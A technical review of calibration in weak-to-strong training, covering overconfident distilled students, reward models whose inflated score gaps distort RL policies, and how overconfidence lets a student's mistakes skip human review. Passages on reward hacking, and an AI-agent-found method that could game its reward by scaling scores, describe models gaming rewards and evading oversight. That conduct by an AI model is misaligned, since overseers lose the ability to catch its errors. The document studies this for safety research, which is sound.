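On-policy distillation raises accuracy but leaves models severely overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem and states its confidence as a number. The teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the attempt, including the stated confidence. A confidence near 1.0 is justified for the teacher because of this help, but the student won't have the solution when people use it.

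The results for one such method, which shows the teacher a correct demonstration, are:

| Model and task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897 → 0.972 | 31.0% → 49.1% | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 → 0.996 | 64.7% → 67.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831 → 0.882 | 33.8% → 45.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 |
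| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 → 0.981 | 54.4% → 67.6% | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Distillation reduced overconfidence in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they write that it makes overconfidence worse. Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. The gap also narrowed in all four tests of a second distillation method. The study does show that models can become much more capable and still be 30 to 48 points overconfident.

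Of the four cases, Qwen on tool use showed the clearest damage, which was to ranking. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure gives no credit for ties, and Qwen was stating almost the same confidence every time.

In their remedy, the student still learns its reasoning from the teacher, but the training code replaces the stated confidence with the student's own success rate, measured by sampling and checking several attempts. Eight attempts were enough. On science questions, Olmo's ECE fell from 0.429 to 0.176 with almost no change in accuracy. Qwen's fell from 0.486 to 0.266, but the model became about 12 points underconfident. On tool use, Qwen's ranking score recovered to 0.555.

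The cause of overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues describe applies only loosely here, because a weak supervisor normally knows less than its student. The closest counterpart to their teacher's unjustified certainty is the hardened prediction. Their remedy is more relevant, because the auxiliary confidence loss uses a single target for both the student's answer and its confidence, and they show that training can set the two separately. But their success rate depends on checking attempts against the truth. If the weak supervisor did the checking, the student would learn how often the supervisor agrees with it, which differs from how often it is correct wherever the supervisor is wrong.

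### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually depends only on whether the answer is right. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two on three sizes of Qwen3. They trained the models on commonsense questions or content moderation, with 500 examples each, and tested them on those tasks and on two related datasets. Confidence was the probability of the token that states the decision. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the results are:

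| | Accuracy | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.1% | 19.9% | 18.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.0% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration term | 86.3% | 13.7% | 8.5% |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE below the original models' because the models made fewer mistakes. They were about as certain of their remaining mistakes as before, so the improvement in ECE is misleading. A model that always claims certainty has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the two numbers are nearly equal both before fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

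Yaldiz and colleagues traced this to the way the models reason before they answer. They sampled 64 responses per question from the original models, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no uncertain responses to reward. When they swapped in reasoning from another example that had reached the opposite decision, the model's decision flipped at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty. The final probability therefore mostly reflects the decision reached in the reasoning and indicates little about whether that reasoning is sound.

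The calibration term trains the decision token separately, towards certainty when the answer is right and towards an even split among the options when it is wrong. This closed much of the gap to supervised fine-tuning without lowering average accuracy, but it requires true labels.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that overconfidence can also grow during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on a hard competition set. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the overconfident part of ECE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their model had more room to grow in confidence than the models Yaldiz and colleagues used. It's unclear what this confidence measures, though, because Ma and colleagues define it as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response, which would be close to zero for a long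 solution. The mean of 0.88 suggests they used something like a per-token average, which isn't the probability that an answer is right.

Neither study tests weak labels or a confidence loss, and the good calibration of supervised fine-tuning came from *true* labels. Plain training on soft, well-calibrated weak labels might also reduce an overconfident student's confidence. If the student's initial confidence is 0.99 and the weak label is 0.6, the formula derived earlier gives a confidence of 0.60 after plain training but 0.90 with the confidence loss at α = 0.75. The confidence loss would still lower the student's confidence in this case, but it would preserve much of the overconfidence that plain training would have removed.

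## What goes wrong when an overconfident student serves as a reward model?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to score responses as human judges would, then train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. A strong student could serve as the reward model on tasks that people can't judge reliably. If it is overconfident, it will exaggerate how much better one response is than another. This makes no difference when developers use the scores only to pick the best response from a list, but in reinforcement learning it changes what the policy learns.

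### From probabilities to score gaps

Most reward models take the Bradley–Terry form. The model gives each response a score *r*, and the probability that response A is better than response B is the sigmoid of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The score gap is therefore the logit of the preference probability. Only gaps matter, because adding 10 to every score doesn't change any preference. Burns and colleagues built their reward models this way and used the supervisor's preference probability as the soft weak label.

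Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the correct score gap is log 1.5 = 0.41. A reward model that reports 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and a gap of 2.20, which is 5.4 times too large. As derived earlier, a freely adjustable student reaches exactly 0.9 when the weak label is 0.6, α is 0.75, and the student agrees with its supervisor.

The confidence loss stretches small gaps more than large ones:

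| Weak label | Its score gap | Student's probability at α = 0.75 | Student's score gap | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 2.71 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.975 | 3.66 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.9975 | 5.99 | 1.3 |

When a prompt has several responses, the student can't match all these targets at once, because score gaps add up. Suppose the supervisor prefers A to B and B to C, each with a probability of 0.6, and so prefers A to C with a probability of 0.69. At α = 0.75, the three targets are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. Matching the first two takes a score gap of 2.20 for each pair, which would put A over C at 0.99. If each pair appears equally often in training, the student settles at about 0.85 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.97 for A over C, so its preference between the best and worst responses is even more extreme than the target.

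Reward models can become overconfident even without a confidence loss. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how ordinary Bradley–Terry training can drive preference probabilities to 1. Soft weak labels limit this effect even when the confidence loss is added, so a student trained with the loss could give less extreme probabilities than a conventional reward model that has memorised its hard labels.

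### What a larger gap does to the policy

Developers usually train the policy to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to study reward hacking in image generators:

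$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The trained policy's odds of writing one response rather than another are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 1. The trained policy then writes A 60% of the time with the correct gap of 0.41, and 90% of the time with the inflated gap of 2.20. A smaller β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.2, the odds of A are 7.6 to 1 with the correct gap and 59,049 to 1 with the inflated one.

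If A is the better response, writing it more often does no harm in itself, but the policy moves further from the starting model than the evidence justifies. At β = 1, the KL divergence for this pair rises from 0.02 to 0.37. Developers use the KL penalty partly because a reward model may overrate unfamiliar responses, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) explains, and inflated scores weaken the penalty's protection against this.

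Uniform inflation is easy to offset. Multiplying every reward by *k* gives exp(*kr*/β), which is the same as dividing β by *k*. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that gives the best policy would correct for the inflation without knowing about it. But the developer must be able to tell which policy is best, and weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where that is difficult.

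No single β can offset uneven inflation. Take two prompts, each with two responses that the starting model is equally likely to write. On one prompt the true preference is 0.6, and on the other it is 0.9. The table shows how often the policy writes the better response when the reward model has the stretched gaps from α = 0.75:

| True preference | Correct gaps, β = 1 | Stretched gaps, β = 1 | Stretched gaps, β = 5.4 | Stretched gaps, β = 1.7 |
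|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97.5% | 66% | 90% |

Raising β to 5.4 repairs the close call, but the policy then learns far too little from the clear one.

Some algorithms reduce this problem. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Its standard version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any stretch that is the same for every response to a prompt, even if it differs between prompts. But the division also removes real differences in scale, so nearly equal responses can produce as strong a training signal as very unequal ones. It doesn't correct a stretch that varies among responses to the same prompt.

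Reward models trained without a confidence loss already score somewhat unevenly across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a helpfulness reward model and found that the relationship between scores and their ranks differed from prompt to prompt. This report uses "calibration" in a different sense, since ranks don't measure how often people prefer a response, but the result suggests that the same score gap can mean different things on different prompts.

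The damage is greatest when the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order. If people prefer A 60% of the time but the student gives A a probability of 0.15, the policy at β = 1 writes the worse response 85% of the time. *GARDO* attributes reward hacking to such reversals, where the policy earns a higher score for a worse output. Overconfidence makes each reversal more harmful. Raising β would limit the damage, but the policy would also learn less from the reward gaps that are correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

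### Picking the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy on it. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores does not affect the choice if their order stays the same, even if the change differs between prompts. The uneven stretch in the table above would therefore do no harm.

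A confidence loss can still affect the choice, for better or worse, if it changes the order.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the responses it overrates most. Suppose true quality and the model's error are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum. The best-scoring of 16 responses then has an expected score of about 2.5 but an expected quality of only 1.25. Halving every score would make the scores calibrated estimates of quality, but the same response would still be selected.

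### Experiments on weakly supervised reward models

Burns and colleagues had the least success with reward modelling. On comparisons from ChatGPT's training data, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Their best method was generative fine-tuning, in which the student first learns to predict the text of the prompts and responses without seeing which response people preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Stopping training when the student performed best on true labels raised PGR further, to about 30–40%.

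They report no confidence-loss result for this task. The low PGR is a reason for caution because the earlier formula gives a very low tipping point for a student that barely outperforms a calibrated supervisor.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence loss on reward models. They used supervisors with 1 to 2 billion parameters and students with 8 billion, from the Llama and Qwen families, with three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from it and on the other two datasets in the same category.

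Compared with plain weak-label training, the confidence loss raised accuracy in 6 of 12 tests on the training dataset and lowered it in the other 6, for an average drop of 0.55 points. On the other datasets, it raised accuracy in only 9 of 24 comparisons, but a few large gains brought the average change to +0.1 points. The largest gain was for a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.0%.

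On HelpSteer3 itself, however, the same student's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.9%, below its supervisor's 74.0%. If the supervisor was calibrated, this student could be up to 15 points overconfident at α = 0.5, based on the limit derived earlier. Under plain training, a student that fitted the labels would have been slightly underconfident.

Le and colleagues also used the Llama reward models to choose the best of four responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers:

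| Reward model trained on | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 52.8% |

The differences follow the models' pairwise accuracy on the same data. Since the choice depends only on the order of the reward scores, these results can't show whether the gaps between scores are inflated. Le and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, as Burns and colleagues did. Burns and colleagues ask whether developers can safely optimise against a weakly supervised reward model, and their alignment plan assumes either that this is safe or that only a little optimisation will be needed.

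Wen and colleagues' AI agents found a method that rewards confidence directly and reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. After a short warm-up on weak labels, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves them in the directions that make predictions more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places. In a Bradley–Terry model, swapping the responses always turns *p* into 1 − *p*, so the consistency requirement would have no effect. Multiplying every score by a large number could then earn a high reward without improving any preferences.

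### Does better reward calibration produce a better policy?

Several recent papers measure the calibration of reward models, but accuracy usually changes along with calibration. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, the baseline has an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The best version has an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that better-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be more accurate, though the correlation is imperfect. If a policy did better with one of these models, it would be hard to tell whether better calibration or better accuracy was the cause.

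Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, changing only the reward between runs. One reward came from their company's decision model, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Another came from the next-token probabilities of a judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model as the decision model. They calibrated both on answers from other models, then measured ECE on the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during each training run.

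| Reward | ECE during training | AUROC during training | Policy's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Next-token judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision model halved the calibration error, but the policy trained on its reward had an advantage of 1.3 points, which could be noise (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1, with one training run per reward). Even a clear advantage wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause, because the decision model also ranked answers better. Both rewards were too low on average, so this comparison can't show what harm overconfidence does.

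Agnihotri and Kapoor did find overconfidence when they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. The decision model's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The policy trained with its rewards reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, and this difference was again within the noise. They attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, but their training method subtracts the average reward for each problem, so overrating all answers to a problem equally has no effect. The method depends instead on the margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which was 0.32, compared with 1 for the answer key. About half of the reward for wrong answers was also deliberate, since this version gave partial credit for correct steps.

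They also report that applying a sigmoid to each individual score from a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave an average probability of 0.90 on answers that were right 47% of the time. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, adding a constant to all of them would change the 0.90 but leave every preference the same. The result shows that a single score isn't a probability of being correct, but it doesn't show that the model's preferences are overconfident.

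### Is a correct ranking enough?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to find the best response only needs to rank responses correctly, and doesn't need accurate preference probabilities. This is correct for best-of-*n* selection with a single reward model, but not for KL-penalised training, where two reward models with the same ranking can produce very different policies. *DDO-RM* (2026), which uses reward values to set the probabilities of a whole set of responses, acknowledges that this makes it more sensitive to calibration than methods that use only pairwise order.

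*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared a reward model's preference scores with win rates as judged by another AI model, DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the preference score reached about 0.8, then the relationship weakened. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the raw rewards, reward hacking began after about 1,600 steps and the reward collapsed after 2,500. Training was steady when the rewards were passed through a sigmoid, which limits their size but keeps their order. This suggests that the size of the rewards matters as well as their ranking. However, bounding the rewards also changes the strength of optimisation, so the experiment doesn't isolate calibration, and the same change had little effect on a Qwen model.

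Large score gaps can also be useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B with reward models that differed in accuracy and in how widely they spread their scores. Even if a reward model ranks responses perfectly, a policy can still learn slowly when the scores are nearly equal. A confidence loss might therefore speed up learning by widening the gaps, but the policy would also learn the reward model's mistakes faster.

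Even best-of-*n* selection depends on the size of reward gaps, as well as the ranking, if developers add several rewards together. Suppose a helpfulness model prefers A to B with a probability of 0.6, and a safety model prefers B to A with a probability of 0.75. The reward gaps, in log-odds, are 0.41 for A and 1.10 for B, so B wins. If a confidence loss raises the helpfulness model's probability to 0.9, its gap grows to 2.20 and A wins. Neither model's ranking has changed, but the system now picks the less safe response.

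## What happens to abstention and oversight when the student is overconfident?

Developers can let a capable model abstain by handing items it is unsure about to a person or another system. The model's confidence then determines which answers get checked, so an overconfident student's mistakes can go unreviewed. Confidence also matters when the student and the supervisor disagree and an overseer has to choose between their answers.

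### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose that using a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs *c*. (In earlier formulas, *c* was the student's confidence.) If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, using it unchecked costs 1 − *q* on average, so a review pays whenever the chance of error exceeds *c*. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the same condition from the other side, as Chow's rule:

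$$\text{use the answer only if } q > 1-c$$

They assume that *c* is below 0.5. In a yes-or-no task the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so a review that cost more than 0.5 would never be worthwhile. Only the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of an error matters. *Odds Law* (2026) sets the cut-off at 1 minus this ratio, so a $10 review and a $50 error give the same cut-off as *c* = 0.2.

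That cut-off is 0.8. An answer with a true 0.6 chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.4 if nobody checks it, twice the cost of a review, so it should go to a reviewer. If the student reports 0.9, the answer goes unreviewed because its stated chance of error is only 0.1. Skipping the review raises the expected cost by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. As shown earlier, a confidence loss with α = 0.75 can inflate the student's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9.

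The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that at this cut-off, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Overconfidence therefore costs nothing on answers that really are more than 80% likely to be right. It does harm only on the answers that it lifts over the cut-off, but a confidence loss can lift many of them. If the weak label gives the student's answer a probability of *v*, the student's stated chance of error is (1 − α)(1 − *v*), and the answer goes to review only if

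$$1-v > \frac{c}{1-\alpha}$$

For a student that reported *v*, the right-hand side would be *c*. The confidence loss therefore has the same effect as doubling *c* at α = 0.5 or quadrupling it at α = 0.75. With *c* = 0.2 and α = 0.75, an answer goes to review only if *v* is below 0.2, meaning the student has contradicted a supervisor whose confidence was above 80%. If *c* is 0.25 or more at this α, no answers go to review, because this student makes no predictions in the middle range.

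Fewer reviews can also be an improvement. If every answer has weak-label support of 0.6, both students from the earlier illustration report 0.6 under plain training and send everything to review, for a penalty of 0.2 per item. At α = 0.75, both report 0.9 and send nothing to review. The average penalty then falls to 0.1 per item for the student that is right 90% of the time, but rises to 0.25 for the one that is right 75% of the time.

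Chow's rule also assumes that a review always produces the right answer. In weak-to-strong training, the reviewer may be the weak supervisor itself or a person who finds the task just as hard. If reviewers are wrong with probability *e*, the expected loss from a review is *c* + *e*. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Working without AI help, committees of three were right on 62.5% of the 3,957 items. For such committees, *e* is about 0.375 on average, so even if *c* were zero, a review would reduce expected error only for answers that are less than 62.5% likely to be right.

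### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget?

An abstention policy has a coverage, the share of items the model answers without review, and a selective risk, the error rate on those items.

Of the hundred answers used earlier to illustrate ECE, the model stated 0.9 confidence on 60 and got 45 right, and it stated 0.6 on the other 40 and got 24 right. With a cut-off of 0.8, the 60 confident answers are accepted and the other 40 go to review, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 15/60, or 25%. At *c* = 0.2, the penalty is 15 for the errors and 8 for the reviews, or 23 in total. Reviewing everything would have reduced it to 20. After temperature scaling with *T* = 2, the confidences fall to 0.75 and 0.55, both below the cut-off, so everything goes to review.

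If the developer instead has no cut-off but can review exactly 40 answers, temperature scaling makes no difference, because the 40 least confident answers stay the same. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) formally separates these two problems as a cost-based model and a bounded-coverage model. The developer needs calibrated probabilities near the cut-off under the cost-based model, but only the ranking matters when the number or share of answers to review is fixed.

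*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies how much ranking matters by comparing a model with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a student is right 90% of the time and people review the bottom 10%, perfect ranking leaves no errors among the remaining answers, while random ranking leaves 10% of them wrong. In tests on three image classifiers, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly changed the gap between the classifiers and this ideal. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging can change the order of the items.

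Even with a fixed budget, the student may rank items poorly, and anything that creates ties makes the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot warn against histogram binning, a recalibration method that gives all the scores in a bin the same value, because the choice among tied items is then random. Rounding could do similar damage to a student trained with a confidence loss. At α = 0.75, an idealised student's confidence always lies between 0.75 and 1, so rounding it to whole percentages leaves only 26 possible values for the entire range of weak-label support.

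The developer also has to decide how much of the student's output to review, and the student's ranking only gives the order in which to review it. A developer who estimates selective risk from an overconfident student's probabilities will underestimate it, and may decide to review only 10% when 30% would be better.

### What happened with content moderators

The content-moderation benchmark by Hu, introduced earlier, covers about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Since rescaling with the best-fitting temperature left each model's ranking unchanged, it also left the risk–coverage curve unchanged, which plots selective risk at each level of coverage. The last three columns give selective risk when the model answers everything, its most confident 80% and its most confident half:

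| Model | Best *T* | ECE | Risk, all items | Risk, top 80% | Risk, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.126 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.168 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.195 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.197 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.127 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

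The ECE column would not help someone who can review only a fixed number of items. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, but after people review half the items, OLMo is still wrong nearly six times as often as Qwen2.5-32B on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B needed almost as high a temperature as Llama, yet reviewing half of its items cut its error rate by more than half.

A fixed threshold of 0.8 on the raw scores would let through many answers that should go to review. A rescaled confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a raw confidence of about 0.977 for OLMo and about 0.999996 for Llama, so no single raw threshold would suit both models. Even the rescaled numbers are only approximate for Llama, with an ECE of 0.118. Llama flagged 85% of harmless content, and a single temperature can't correct a bias towards one answer.

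Hu also compared the confidence a model stated on a scale from 1 to 10 with the probability it gave to its chosen option. The stated confidence was better calibrated, but for all six models, the option probability was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A developer who chose the signal with the lower ECE would therefore have had the worse one for deciding which answers to review.

The simple cost rule treats all errors alike, but in moderation a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that missing harmful content costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.2. A verdict of "harmless" needs review whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%. At α = 0.75, an idealised student that answers "harmless" reports only a quarter of the weak label's probability of harm, so the item goes to review only when the weak label exceeds 8%. If the weak label is right, accepting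 the verdict at 8% has an expected cost of 0.8, four times that of a review. More serious errors push the cut-off closer to 0 or 1, where even small distortions in the student's probabilities start to matter.

### Asking whether the student knows the answer

Instead of relying on the student's probability, researchers can train a separate judgement of whether the student knows the answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses such a judgement during training, rather than in deployment, to decide which labels the student learns from. It adds a second output to the student, called P(IK), for "the probability that I know". The researchers trained this output by having the student answer questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and marking each answer right or wrong using the true labels.

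If P(IK) is above 0.8 for a new question, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the test accuracies were:

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
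| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% |

Selective training was the most accurate method in every row. The second row shows the risk of the confidence loss most clearly, because the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. With α = 0.5 and a calibrated supervisor, that student could be up to 20 points overconfident under the limit derived earlier.

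The comparison gives selective training an advantage, though, because its student also learned from true labels on ARC. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, training P(IK) alongside the main task without using it to choose labels reached 90.0% on SciQ, 82.6% on BoolQ and 82.3% on CosmosQA, which matched or beat the confidence loss on all three. On SciQ, it accounted for about three quarters of the gain over plain training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra supervised data, and the rest from choosing labels and adjusting the weak ones.

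It's also doubtful that the resulting student is well calibrated. If its own answers enter training as hard labels, as the description suggests, they act like a confidence loss with α = 1 on those questions. An answer the student has perhaps an 80% chance of knowing becomes a target of 100%. This is an inference, because the researchers measured accuracy and PGR, not calibration. P(IK) might be a better score for abstention than the student's final probability, since it is trained on whether answers were right.

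That depends on whether P(IK) works beyond the questions it was trained on. Training it on ARC instead of on each test's own dataset lowered its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89 on SciQ, from 0.85 to 0.79 on BoolQ and from 0.88 to 0.80 on CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it fell from 0.69 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers see some generalisation in these results, which is fair for the reading and science questions. But P(IK) transferred worst to maths, and an overseer would most want a warning signal on hard, unfamiliar tasks. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 on P(IK) also requires P(IK) to be calibrated, which AUROC doesn't measure.

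### Letting a weaker model predict the mistakes

The warning signal can also come from another model. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used the probabilities of a different and often weaker model to estimate whether GPT-4 would be right. On 9 of 12 question-answering datasets, these probabilities ranked GPT-4's answers by likely correctness better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did. Combining the two signals did best on all 12. The other model was useful even though nobody had trained it to predict GPT-4's mistakes, presumably because some of the same questions were hard for both.

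In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a small open model's internal representation of a question whether a stronger model would answer it correctly. They tested 15 small models and two strong ones on six benchmarks. With Llama3-8b as the small model, AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. Using the probe to decide which answers to accept raised the stronger model's accuracy on accepted answers by up to 17.9%.

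The probe uses only the question, not the student's probabilities, so a confidence loss can't inflate its estimates directly. But it therefore gives a right answer and a careless wrong answer to the same question the same score. The probe also did worse on benchmarks that require more reasoning and transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for questions like those in its training data, after someone has checked the stronger model's answers to enough of them.

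*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results, but for transfer between models. It trains Qwen3-8B on the past answers of several models and finds that the ability to predict correctness carries over between model families. The wording of an answer was a strong clue to its correctness, and a probe that reads only the question can't use it. This transfer would help a developer who replaces one student with another on the same task. It doesn't solve the weak-to-strong problem, where the student moves to tasks on which nobody can check enough answers to train a predictor.

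### When student and supervisor disagree

Sometimes the overseer has both answers and must pick one. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6. If the two judgements are independent evidence and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.64$$

Odds of 0.64 to 1 are a probability of 0.39, so the overseer should answer "no". If overconfidence has raised the student's calibrated 0.6 to 0.9, the second factor is 9 and the pooled probability is 0.79. The overseer now answers "yes", although neither model has new evidence about the question. This is the same stretch as in the earlier reward-model example, and here it has the same effect as counting the student's calibrated vote 5.4 times.

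An inflated probability can also lead the overseer to skip a review. At *c* = 0.25, the cut-off for using an answer is 0.75. With calibrated probabilities, the overseer would be only 61% sure of "no" and would ask for a review, for an expected loss of 0.25. With the inflated probability, the overseer would be 79% sure of "yes" and skip the review, which raises the expected loss to 0.61.

This calculation depends on both assumptions. If 80% of such questions had the answer "yes" and both models' probabilities already reflected this, multiplying their odds would count the 80% base rate twice. Correcting for this lowers the honest pooled probability from 0.39 to 0.14.

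The bigger problem is that the student's judgement isn't independent of the supervisor's, because the student trained on the supervisor's labels. In the extreme case, the student's calibrated probability of 0.6 already reflects all of the supervisor's information. The correct pooled probability is then 0.6 and the correct answer is "yes", whereas with independent evidence they would be 0.39 and "no". So even when the student is perfectly calibrated, the overseer has to work out how much of its judgement comes from the supervisor, which is difficult.

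Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of supervisors and their students overlap. They trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 of the tasks from Burns and colleagues, using the auxiliary confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they started less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two models. An overseer also learns less from the agreement of two models that share most of their mistakes.

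Their average accuracies also show how often the student should win an argument. Supervisors were right 79.2% of the time and trained students 82.5%. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of items, with *A* and *s* as the accuracies of the student and supervisor, the student is right on this share of the disagreements:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{A-s}{2D}$$

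With *D* = 15%, for example, the student would be right in 61% of disagreements. At α = 0.75, an idealised student is at least 75% confident in every disagreement, which would be justified only if *D* were below about 7%. At α = 0.5, a student that overrules an 80% confident supervisor is 60% confident, close to its 61% accuracy in disagreements.

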